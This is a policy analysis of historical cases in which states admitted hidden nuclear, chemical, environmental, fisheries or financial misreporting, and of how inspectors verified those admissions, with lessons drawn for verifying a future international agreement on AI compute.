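On 23 August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, from about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to roughly 90 per cent for weapons. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes several other undeclared activities that South Korea had acknowledged by November.

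| Activity | Period | Material used | Declared result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–81 | 700 g of uranium oxide powder | A very small amount of uranium at 0.72% uranium-235 |
| Plutonium separation | 1981–82 | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, irradiated in a reactor | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel; under 40 mg expected in the separated solution |
| Conversion to uranium metal | 1980s | Uranium from domestic ore and imported phosphate | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal |
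| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal | 200 mg of enriched uranium, 10.2% uranium-235 on average and up to 77% |

South Korea had far too little material for a bomb. The IAEA's benchmark for one weapon is 8 kilograms of plutonium, more than 11,000 times the 0.7 grams in the irradiated fuel. The laser experiments were more worrying for the technique than for the amount, because they reached 77 per cent enrichment, far above the level ordinary power reactors need.

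The IAEA had sought access to South Korea's laser centre before South Korea admitted the laser work. South Korea refused requests to visit in December 2002 and April 2003. It allowed a visit in March 2004 but no environmental sampling, and still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. The admission appeared voluntary because South Korea made it in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires broader declarations and gives inspectors more access.

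South Korea took even longer to acknowledge the plutonium. In November 1997, inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul. South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium when the IAEA raised the matter in 1999, and did so only in March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the result. Its earlier records had also been false, since it had reported the irradiated fuel as unirradiated waste.

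The August declaration was also incomplete. South Korea disclosed some of the conversion work only after inspectors began checking, and the chemical enrichment only after the IAEA asked about information from open sources. Some parts of an admission can therefore be voluntary while others are forced, which would make it hard for a compute agreement to promise a fixed reward for "voluntary" disclosure.

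### How far inspectors could check South Korea's account

The first IAEA team arrived within a week of the August declaration. Inspectors interviewed scientists, took samples and placed seals on dismantled equipment. They also visited the companies that had made the laser components and a chemical plant that had supplied the uranium. IAEA analysts modelled the laser equipment on a computer and found that it could have produced the enrichment levels South Korea had declared. Early samples of the product also matched the declared average of about 10 per cent.

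Inspectors had less success with the uranium metal. They verified the 133 kilograms that remained, but could not confirm that South Korea had made only 154, because it had dismantled the three laboratories in 1994. Material that supposedly came from a Korean coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, although mined ore should yield natural uranium. South Korea also had no operating records for the plutonium experiment.

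South Korea said that its government had neither known about nor authorised the experiments. It said that some 14 scientists had worked on the laser project and that only the institute's president had approved it. The IAEA planned to investigate this further, but it could establish a breach without settling the question, because South Korea had to report the material whether or not ministers knew about it. Under the MIRI draft, a party would also have to report a company's training run whether or not its government knew.

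On 26 November 2004, three months after South Korea's August declaration, the chairman of the IAEA Board summarized the Board's view in a public statement (IAEA, 2004). The Board considered the failure to report a matter of "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued. It also welcomed South Korea's corrective actions. It made no formal finding of non-compliance and did not report the country to the Security Council.

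### Did Iran receive harsher treatment for the same offence?

An Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. Over the next year, Iran acknowledged several undeclared activities, including laser enrichment and separating a small amount of plutonium. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006.

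*The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009) accuses the IAEA of treating South Korea more leniently than Iran. The IAEA issued reports on both countries in the same week of November 2004. South Korea had used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium in its laser experiments, and Iran had used 8 kilograms in similar work. According to the article, the IAEA kept investigating Iran, while South Korea did not receive "even a slap on the wrist".

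The comparison of the laser experiments is fair, but the article goes too far in claiming that South Korea had done everything Iran did up to 2003. Iran had imported almost two tonnes of uranium in 1991 without reporting it and was building a large centrifuge plant at Natanz. Iran's programme was bigger and still growing, whereas the IAEA had found no sign that South Korea's experiments had continued.

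Supporters of the Board's decision can also point to South Korea's cooperation after August 2004, when it gave inspectors timely information and access to people and sites, whereas Iran changed its account of its programme several times. The evidence on intent is weaker. South Korea said the plutonium experiment served only its scientists' curiosity, which fits the tiny amounts involved but is hard to prove. Its refusals in 2002 and 2003 and its false records from the 1980s show that it had not always cooperated.

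These are good reasons for a milder response to South Korea, but it had still broken its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's report lists four groups of failures to report. A paper published by the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium describes the cases of South Korea and Egypt, which had also failed to declare nuclear work, as "effectively cases of non-compliance". Quantity does not explain the difference in treatment either, because 100 milligrams of plutonium were enough for a formal finding of non-compliance against Romania.

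The Board could have treated South Korea as it had treated Libya eight months earlier, by finding non-compliance and reporting it only for information. That would have kept the judgment of whether a state had broken its obligations separate from the decision about how to respond. A compute agreement could separate them more firmly by having the secretariat decide whether a violation occurred and the parties decide what to do about it. Governments would then find it harder to excuse a friendly state's violation by denying it happened.

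### Iran after two decades

After the 2006 report, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and help the inspectors. Iran did not comply, so the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. It suspended the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, and they came back into force in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

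By then the IAEA had begun a second investigation of Iran, into traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The first investigation lasted from 2002 to 2015, and the second began in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). This time Iran did not give the inspectors a satisfactory explanation. On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance (quoted in Deccan Herald, *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties*).

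Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined soon afterwards. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. A second war, which began in February 2026, also brought strikes on nuclear sites. The Board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 23 countries voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto its decisions.

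The IAEA now knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before the strikes. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent in June 2025, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot check. Its report of 13 November 2026 says that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use.

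Iran now openly withholds the reports, so it no longer resembles a state making an admission. Its ambassador to the IAEA argues that the strikes have made safe access "materially impossible". According to the Arms Control Association, President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The strikes gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out and may have buried evidence, regardless of their effect on its ability to enrich uranium. Similarly, bombing an undeclared data centre would destroy both the chips and the logs that inspectors might have used to learn what the chips were used for and where the finished model went.

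### Chemical weapons in Albania and Libya

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify both steps. If they know where to look, they can weigh chemical agents and count shells, which is simpler than reconstructing an experiment.

Albania had joined the convention in the 1990s without declaring any weapons. In late 2002, its authorities identified about 16 tonnes of mustard agent in a bunker near Tirana, left over from the communist period. Albania declared the stockpile the following year. The United States paid for most of its destruction, and in July 2007 Albania became the first country to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons under the convention. The government had little reason to hide an old stockpile it did not want, and outside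 money removed the main practical obstacle.

Libya's chemical declaration proved less reliable. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004, as part of the same policy change that ended its nuclear programme, and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities told the OPCW about an undeclared stock, including several hundred shells and other munitions filled with mustard agent. Inspectors examined them in January 2012, and Libya finished destroying its mustard agent in early 2014.

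Inspectors had confirmed much of what Gaddafi declared, but this had told them little about what he had not declared. His confession had still seemed a model, and Western governments had rewarded Libya by lifting sanctions and restoring relations. Confirming State A's first data centre could likewise mislead a compute secretariat about whether State A has others.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

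Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American military action, after a sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It submitted its first declaration within 30 days of the convention taking effect there. The OPCW judged the declaration incomplete and set up a special team to fill the gaps, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*.

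The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team compared samples, documents and interviews with what Syria had reported. President Bashar al-Assad's government amended its declaration more than a dozen times. It usually disclosed more after inspectors found an inconsistency, so each amendment settled one question but gave them reason to doubt the rest of the declaration. For more than a decade, the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete.

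In 2021, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights because it had repeatedly used toxic gas. They had never imposed this penalty on any state before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The suspension did not lead Assad's government to reveal its hidden weapons. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began working with inspectors within months.

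Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW soon received information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved in its chemical weapons program, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. By January 2026, inspectors had visited 23 sites in about ten months. At that pace, visiting 100 sites would take more than three and a half years. By March, the OPCW (2026) had reached its 150th monthly report on Syria, and 19 issues in the original declaration remained open, according to Skai's *ΟΗΕ*.

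In May 2026, an OPCW team found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. Eurasia Review's *Syria* reports that the Syrian government had by then supported 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In June, Syria expanded its declaration to include another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*.

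The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus in July. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified in Syria since 2014. In early November they found what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. The Council therefore rewarded Syria's cooperation while the search was still under way and did not wait for a complete account, which might never come.

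Syria's new government is willing to cooperate, but obstacles remain. Some sites are mined or otherwise dangerous. Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, said in September that Israeli attacks had at times completely stopped the destruction work and forced planned visits to be cancelled, according to Arab News. The new authorities also have to piece together the details of a programme they did not run. France told the Security Council in June that the discovery was only beginning to reveal how much Assad's government had hidden.

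Russia's UN ambassador accused the OPCW of dragging out the process and focusing on blaming the government of Assad, Russia's former ally, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The new government has a motive to blame its predecessor, so investigators should check its claims about who ordered attacks. But this objection casts little doubt on the physical finds, because OPCW inspectors examined the munitions themselves and then verified that Syria had destroyed the bombs.

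### Two Soviet admissions

In 1983, American satellites revealed a large radar station under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help direct a nationwide missile defence. Soviet officials falsely claimed that the station was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

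The Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the unfinished station in 1987. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar, and the next month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the radar was an open violation of the treaty. The dismantling took several years, and the United States could follow it by satellite. Because the radar had never entered service, taking it down largely undid the violation. An undeclared data centre would resemble this case only if State A admitted to it before training a model there.

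The Soviet biological weapons programme was much harder to check. The Soviet Union helped draft the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors. It then built a large secret programme, partly within civilian research institutes. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of them, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in violation of the convention and ordered it to end.

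Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to mutual visits. British and American experts visited civilian sites in Russia, and Russian experts visited sites in the other two countries, including some owned by private companies. But the three governments could not agree on terms for visiting military laboratories, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. The US State Department has said in recent years that it believes Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

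Yeltsin may have wanted to close the programme, but his admission did not give foreign experts access to the military laboratories that mattered most. A head of government might likewise admit an undeclared training run without being able or willing to make the armed forces open their data centres. The countries that requested the visits also had to open some of their own companies' sites in return. An AI agreement with mutual visits would place the same burden on private laboratories that had broken no rules.

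### What made an admission verifiable?

Inspectors had most success with large physical objects that a cooperative state still possessed. Albania's mustard agent was in a bunker, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was visible from space. Past activity was harder to verify even when a state cooperated, as in South Korea, where the uranium laboratories had been dismantled. A biological programme leaves behind knowledge and small samples that scientists can hide or use in ordinary medical research.

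If a state admitted an undeclared training run, inspectors could count the chips and verify their removal, much as they did with chemical munitions, but the model and the engineers' knowledge would be more like the biological case.

A change of government helped in Romania, Libya and Syria, because the new leaders had little reason to protect the old programme. It was not enough in Russia, where the military kept control of important sites, and it was not necessary in South Korea or Albania. Access seems to have mattered more than who held power. Syria's new government could offer inspectors documents, witnesses and entry to sites, and within about 15 months the inspectors found weapons they had missed for a decade.

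Satellite images, two plutonium particles and a defector's account also each gave other governments independent evidence to check admissions against. Without such evidence, a partial confession can pass for a full one, as Libya's chemical declaration did until 2011. Some admissions that now look complete may not be, so these cases cannot show how often states confess fully.

| Case | What the state admitted | What prompted it | What inspectors or other governments did | Time taken | What followed |
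|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, nuclear, 1992 | Separating about 100 mg of plutonium in 1985 | New government | Special inspection by invitation | Finding within the year | Report to the Security Council for information |
| Libya, nuclear, 2003–04 | Secret conversion and enrichment programme | Secret talks, intercepted shipment | Inspections, removal of equipment | Under 3 months to a finding, over 4 years to routine inspections | Report for information, no new sanctions |
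| South Korea, nuclear, 2004 | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments, 154 kg of uranium metal | New reporting duties, IAEA samples and questions | Visits, interviews, sampling, seals | 3 months to the Board's conclusion | Criticism, no formal finding |
| Iran, nuclear, from 2003 | Enrichment and plutonium work; later uranium traces remain unexplained | Exposure by an opposition group | Long investigations, now without access to key sites | Over 20 years, unfinished | UN sanctions, second referral in 2026 |
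| Albania, chemical, 2003 | About 16 tonnes of mustard agent | Identification of an old stockpile | Verified the stock and its destruction | About 4 years | Destruction with American funding |
| Libya, chemical, 2011 | Munitions missing from its 2004 declaration | New government | Examined the munitions, verified destruction | About 2 years | Destruction |
| Syria, chemical, from 2013 | Repeated additions to its declaration, then hidden weapons in 2026 | Inspectors' questions, then a new government | Assessment team, site visits, sampling | Over 12 years, unfinished | Loss of voting rights in 2021, return in 2026 |
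| Soviet Union, Krasnoyarsk radar, 1989 | Building a radar that the treaty banned | American satellite evidence and pressure | Satellite monitoring, a visit by congressmen | 6 years to the admission | Dismantling |
| Russia, biological, 1992 | Continuing a banned weapons programme | Defector's account, new government | Mutual visits to civilian sites | Visits lapsed after a few years | No access to military laboratories, continuing dispute |

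## What happened when states admitted misreporting to environmental, fisheries and financial bodies?

Environmental, fisheries and financial bodies deal with wrong or missing reports far more often than weapons inspectors do, and several have standing rules for governments that admit to them. How much these bodies could do about an admission depended largely on what they could withhold. The parties to the ozone treaty could withhold grants, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) could stop its loans. The whaling commission had nothing to withhold when a Russian official revealed in 1993 that Soviet whalers had falsified their catches.

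### How the ozone treaty handles a confession

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of substances that damage the ozone layer and requires each party to report its figures every year. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides its secretariat. Under the non-compliance procedure in UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), a case can begin when one party submits concerns about another with supporting information, when the secretariat raises a problem it has noticed, or when a party reports itself.

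A party may report itself if it concludes that it cannot fully comply "despite having made its best, bona fide efforts", and it must explain what caused the failure. This clause suits a government that tried and fell short. State A, which ran an undeclared data centre for a year, could hardly claim that it had done its best to report it. A compute agreement that copied the clause would need separate terms for parties that deliberately concealed something.

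An Implementation Committee of ten parties considers each case and looks for an "amicable solution". The party concerned may take part in the discussion but not in drafting the recommendations. The committee may gather information on a party's territory only if that party invites it. In July 2026 a secretariat official said that, as far as he knew, the committee had never done so.

The procedure is also slow. A party has three months to answer another party's concerns, and the secretariat may take up to six months to pass the case to the committee.

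The committee only makes recommendations, and the annual Meeting of the Parties decides what to do. UNEP's *Annex V* lists three kinds of response:

- assistance, including money, technology, training and help with collecting data
- cautions
- suspension of particular rights and privileges under the treaty, such as trade or access to funding

### Late, wrong and excessive figures

Most cases are fairly routine. In 2025, the parties declared Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe in non-compliance because they had not reported their 2024 data by 31 October. According to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), three of them had since sent figures showing they had kept within their limits. Armenia had still not reported, and the committee urged it to do so by mid-September 2026.

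The parties recorded the breach because the deadline had passed, so they did not have to decide whether any of the four states had meant to hide something. They then responded mildly.

Zambia reported consuming hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerants, equivalent to about 858,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of about 700,000. A review found that officials had mistakenly counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as their ingredients. Zambia checked the corrected figures against its customs and statistical records, and the committee closed the case.

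Both sets of records belonged to the Zambian government, so they were not independent evidence. The treaty offers a better check because one country's reported exports can be compared with another's reported imports. For 2024, parties named the destination of 99 per cent of the exports they reported and the source of 72 per cent of the imports. The same comparison would work for chip sales but not for training runs, which do not cross a border.

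Israel reported itself for exceeding its limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). In 2024 it consumed 4.33 tonnes, weighted by the harm each HCFC does to ozone, when its limit was 1.60. The government explained that a wartime emergency order of November 2023 had lifted import limits for defence and medical uses. By 2025 consumption had fallen to 0.47 tonnes, within the limit.

The case shows that a government may admit a breach even when the armed forces are involved. But Israel sent its explanation on 30 September 2025, almost two years after the order and on the day its 2024 figures were due, so the other parties learned of the excess no sooner than they would have from an ordinary report. The delay did little harm in the case of refrigerants, but it would account for most of the damage in an agreement meant to give early warning.

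### Russia admits that it will miss a deadline

Russia's case in the 1990s was much larger. It mainly concerned a missed target, although Russia's data were also incomplete. The treaty required industrialised countries to stop producing and consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and several other substances by 1 January 1996, with limited exceptions. Russia first warned the other parties in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline. In May 1995, it asked for relief in a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine.

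Russia had not formally reported itself, but the Implementation Committee decided to treat its statement as a self-report, and Russia went along with this and attended the meetings (Werksman, *Compliance and Transition*, 1996). Russia was itself a member of the committee when the case was taken up in August 1995 (UNEP, *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure*, 1995).

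Russia asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its trade, arguing that the collapse of the Soviet Union was beyond its control. It also admitted that it had met its earlier targets only because of its industrial slump, not its policies. This admission was useful to the other parties because accurate reports of falling production had made Russia's progress look more secure than it was.

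In December 1995, the Meeting of the Parties combined help for Russia with a penalty. Under UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, Russia could export the controlled substances to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, but had to ensure those countries did not resell them. The parties recommended international aid for Russia, on condition that it report annually and settle any questions about its reports with the committee.

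Russia objected strongly and demanded a vote. The meeting still adopted the decision "by consensus", relying on the secretariat's view that a single objection did not prevent consensus. A compute agreement would need a similar rule to stop a party that had broken the agreement from vetoing the response.

Russia also complained that the parties had chosen the harshest measure before trying milder ones. Developing countries that competed with Russia to sell these substances had an interest in the outcome, and had pressed for wider export restrictions than the committee had proposed. The parties to a compute agreement would have a similar conflict of interest, since they would be judging a rival in AI.

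### Paying for compliance

The aid came mainly from the Global Environment Facility, a fund that helps countries pay for environmental projects. Werksman explains that the fund released its money in three instalments and would not pay the second until the treaty's secretariat confirmed that Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily. Ignoring a request for data might therefore have delayed millions of dollars in aid to Russia.

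According to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), successive Russian environment agencies withdrew from the work, and the project used its technical assistance budget to keep regulation and international reporting going. The fund eventually spent about $52.4 million on the whole project.

Russia's consumption of the main CFCs, again weighted by their effect on ozone, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. Russia was still in breach because it should have consumed almost none. UNEP notes that other countries helped to clarify Russia's trade figures for 1996. In 1998, the parties agreed to treat Russia like a party in good standing as long as it made progress towards ending production and consumption by 1 June 2000. In UNEP's *Decision X/26*, the parties also cautioned Russia that they might cut off its supplies of CFCs if it failed.

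Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. Its factories produced 14,196 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1998, 18,778 in 1999 and 28,975 in 2000, so production doubled while the government was promising to end it. The World Bank concluded that businesses had little reason to switch to alternatives while the substances were cheap and available, and that producers would keep supplying the substances unless paid to stop.

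Donors therefore paid to close the factories. UNEP's *Decision XIII/17* states that Russia stopped producing CFCs on 20 December 2000. edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports that the World Bank paid seven companies $17.3 million after confirming that they had shut their plants, and that it planned to monitor the sites for another five years. Russia's data for 2001 confirmed that the phase-out was complete, and UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* commends Russia for its efforts.

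Production ended almost exactly five years after the original deadline. Russia got roughly the extra time it had asked for, although the parties never formally granted it. They kept the deadline in force, recorded each breach and made Russia report on its progress. This probably protected the treaty better than an extension would have.

Scholars disagree about whether treaties should manage non-compliance or punish it, and this case offers support for both views. It is less useful as a guide to handling concealment, because Russia admitted the problem more than a year in advance and outsiders could check that a chemical plant had closed. Paying State A to close its undeclared data centre would be harder to justify, because other governments might build secret ones in the hope of being paid to close them.

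### North Korea had little to lose

The parties were much slower to act against North Korea, which exceeded its agreed HCFC limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024. They cautioned it several times before suspending its HCFC trade with all other parties in 2025. UNEP calls this the first use of suspension under the procedure. Werksman had argued that the parties could only have limited Russia's exports by using the same power to suspend, but they had worded that decision as permission to trade with certain countries.

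The suspension has had little visible effect. No party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, and only a few had reported small imports from it. North Korea says it cannot comply without equipment and aid, which UN sanctions over its weapons programmes block. The secretariat struggled to contact the government, and in July 2026 the committee was considering holding an online workshop and using a third country as a go-between.

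### Measuring the air instead of reading the reports

In the CFC-11 case, scientists discovered a violation that no government had admitted. CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no new production since 2010. It breaks down slowly in the atmosphere at a roughly known rate, so scientists can calculate how quickly its concentration should fall. If it falls more slowly, someone is probably still releasing it:

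emissions = amount destroyed in a year + change in the total amount in the air

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. Old foam and demolished buildings also release CFC-11, but the team concluded that these sources probably could not explain the increase and that someone was making more CFC-11.

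Global measurements could not show who was responsible. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and wind models, to trace roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Some Chinese foam makers had already told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11. China stepped up inspections but said it had found little illegal production. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level. The parties never formally found China in non-compliance.

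This check was unusually good because an outsider could make it without China's permission and the emissions were hard to avoid. It still took about five years to reveal the problem, and there were too few stations to trace all of the increase. UNEP says the treaty's fund has since set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects.

Scientists have found a similar discrepancy for HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Reported emissions dropped sharply around 2014, but air measurements did not show the same fall. NRDC, an American environmental group, cites studies suggesting that eastern and northern China could account for 20 to 50 per cent of the difference. In 2025, according to UNEP, the parties invited the countries concerned to examine their own emissions. Air samples can show that reports are wrong without establishing which country must correct them.

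Training a model does not release anything so distinctive, since a data centre's heat does not reveal what its chips are computing.

### Why the Paris Agreement's committee cannot suspend anyone

The Paris Agreement on climate change has a much weaker noncompliance procedure than the Montreal Protocol. *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* groups Montreal's procedure with the older ones and Paris's with the newer ones. Article 15 of the Paris Agreement creates a committee of 12 experts that must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee cannot fine a country or suspend its rights.

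The committee can begin a case on its own if a country has not submitted a climate plan or a compulsory report. It may then talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, recommend an action plan or publish a finding that the report is missing. It needs the country's consent to take up a report that was submitted but has serious and persistent flaws. A country may also refer itself to the committee.

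These limits reflect the bargain behind the agreement, in which each country sets its own target for cutting emissions. A soft procedure made it easier for nearly every state to join. A compute agreement could adopt a similar procedure for the same reason, and it might work well for governments that lack the staff to compile a declaration. But it would do little to deter a government that was deliberately hiding a training run.

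### Japan's tuna quota

Fisheries bodies often have a penalty available because they already set each country's catch limit. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna sets a total catch and divides it among its members. In the mid-2000s, Australian officials suspected that more southern bluefin was passing through Japanese markets than Japan's fleet and importers had declared. The members commissioned a review of those markets and another of Australia's tuna farms.

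In 2006, Japan acknowledged that its fleet had exceeded its southern bluefin tuna quota the year before. The head of Australia's fisheries authority said publicly that the excess was about 178,000 tonnes over 20 years. Japan rejected such estimates and questioned Australia's own catch figures, because Australian farmers estimated the weight of the live fish they put in their pens. Members of the commission that manages the fishery kept its reviews of the two countries' figures confidential, so outsiders could not judge the evidence.

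The commission's members agreed on a response and on better monitoring without agreeing on what had happened. They cut Japan's annual quota from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for five years from 2007. Japan gave up 15,325 tonnes in total, which was a severe penalty for one year's excess but less than 9 per cent of the Australian estimate. From 2010, the members also required a tag and documents for each fish.

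Other fisheries bodies have a standing formula for deducting excess catch from later limits. Under a 1996 rule, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas makes this deduction when a country exceeds its limit for certain species. If the country does so in two consecutive periods, the commission can deduct at least 125 per cent of the excess and, if necessary, restrict trade.

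Deducting excess catch from a later quota is easy to calculate and leaves little room for favouritism, but it is a weak deterrent when detection is unlikely. If a fleet takes 100 tonnes too many and has a one in four chance of detection, an ordinary tonne-for-tonne deduction will take back only 25 tonnes on average. The commission would have to deduct 400 tonnes on detection for the fleet to gain nothing on average. Deductions also give a country that confesses a reason to understate the excess.

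A compute agreement could deduct an undeclared training run from a party's later allowance, but only if it set allowances, which neither Daley's design nor the MIRI draft does. The deduction would also be a less complete remedy than it is in fisheries, where smaller catches give the stock time to recover, because the model from the undeclared run would still exist.

### Soviet whaling

The Soviet Union falsified its whaling reports for decades. Alexey Yablokov, an environmental adviser to President Yeltsin, made this public in 1993, after the country had dissolved. Soviet fleets had reported killing 2,710 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere after the Second World War, but had actually killed more than 48,000. Later research by Russian and American scientists found that Soviet whalers had killed about 534,000 whales of all species worldwide and left about 180,000 of them out of their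 reports.

The researchers could reconstruct these figures because the fleets had kept accurate secret records as well as false public ones. Some Soviet biologists had preserved copies, in one case tens of thousands of records of individual whales. A government that hides a large project still needs to keep track of it, so it will often have accurate records.

The International Whaling Commission had no way to punish Russia after its admission. The commission's 1946 convention leaves each government to punish its own whalers, and the Soviet government had organised the fraud. The commission could not impose fines. It also had no quota to cut, because Soviet commercial whaling had ended in 1987 and the commission had already set commercial quotas at zero for every country. An international observer scheme had begun only in 1972, after most of the illegal killing.

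The true figures still helped scientists, who had relied on the false ones to estimate how many whales had once lived in the Southern Ocean. They came too late for the whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand that had closed in the early 1960s as humpbacks disappeared. By then, the other members of the commission had lost the whales and could no longer respond to the misreporting.

### What the IMF does about false figures

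The IMF lends to governments in financial difficulty and monitors the economies of all its members. Article VIII of its founding agreement requires members to supply the data it needs, including figures on reserves, trade and national income. They do not have to give details that would reveal the affairs of individual people or companies. If a member can supply the data but does not, the Executive Board can ask it to correct the problem, censure it and eventually bar it from borrowing.

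The IMF has separate rules for borrowers. It pays out most loans in instalments, and the country must meet certain conditions before each one. If a government receives an instalment after wrongly reporting that it kept its borrowing below an agreed ceiling, the IMF can ask it to repay that money once the error is discovered, normally within 30 days. This applies even if the government made an honest mistake.

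The IMF's Board can waive repayment if the difference was minor or temporary, or if the country has since taken corrective action. A government that confesses can therefore ask for a waiver, and the IMF might in return demand an audit, a new law on state borrowing or the publication of all government debts. A compute agreement could similarly restore a party's access to shared information in return for an inspection or a new licensing law.

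### Mozambique's hidden loans

In 2013 and 2014, three state-owned companies in Mozambique borrowed about $2 billion with government guarantees, supposedly for coastal security, tuna fishing and shipyards. The IMF knew about the tuna company's $850 million but not about more than $1 billion owed by the other two. The government acknowledged the hidden debts in April 2016, after press reports had exposed them.

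The IMF stopped its payments to Mozambique, and other donors suspended their support for the national budget. The currency fell sharply, and in January 2017 the government missed a payment on its international bonds. The IMF also pressed for an independent audit. The auditors reported in 2017 that they could not establish how the companies had spent about $500 million, partly because the companies had not supplied all the information requested.

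The IMF gave Mozambique emergency loans after a cyclone in 2019 and during the pandemic, but did not approve another full programme until May 2022, six years after the admission. In August 2024, a New York jury convicted Manuel Chang, who had been finance minister when the companies took out their loans, of conspiracy to commit fraud and money laundering.

The IMF eventually resumed lending without a full account of the missing money. That was probably reasonable, since ordinary Mozambicans were bearing much of the cost and the auditors seemed unlikely to learn much more. A compute secretariat would face a similar choice if State A reformed its reporting but could not explain all of its past computing.

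### Senegal confesses for its predecessor

In Senegal, President Bassirou Diomaye Faye took office in April 2024, and that September his prime minister, Ousmane Sonko, announced that the previous government had published false figures for debt and the budget deficit. Like the Greek government that revised its predecessor's deficit figures in 2009, the new government had a political motive to expose the misreporting. Macky Sall, the former president, denied wrongdoing.

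Senegal's Court of Auditors checked the politicians' claims and in February 2025 put public debt at the end of 2023 at 99.7 per cent of national income, not the 74.4 per cent previously reported. The estimates kept rising as officials found more loans and counted the debts of state companies, and IMF staff later put public debt at about 132 per cent for the end of 2024. The government had admitted the misreporting voluntarily, but its first figures were far from complete.

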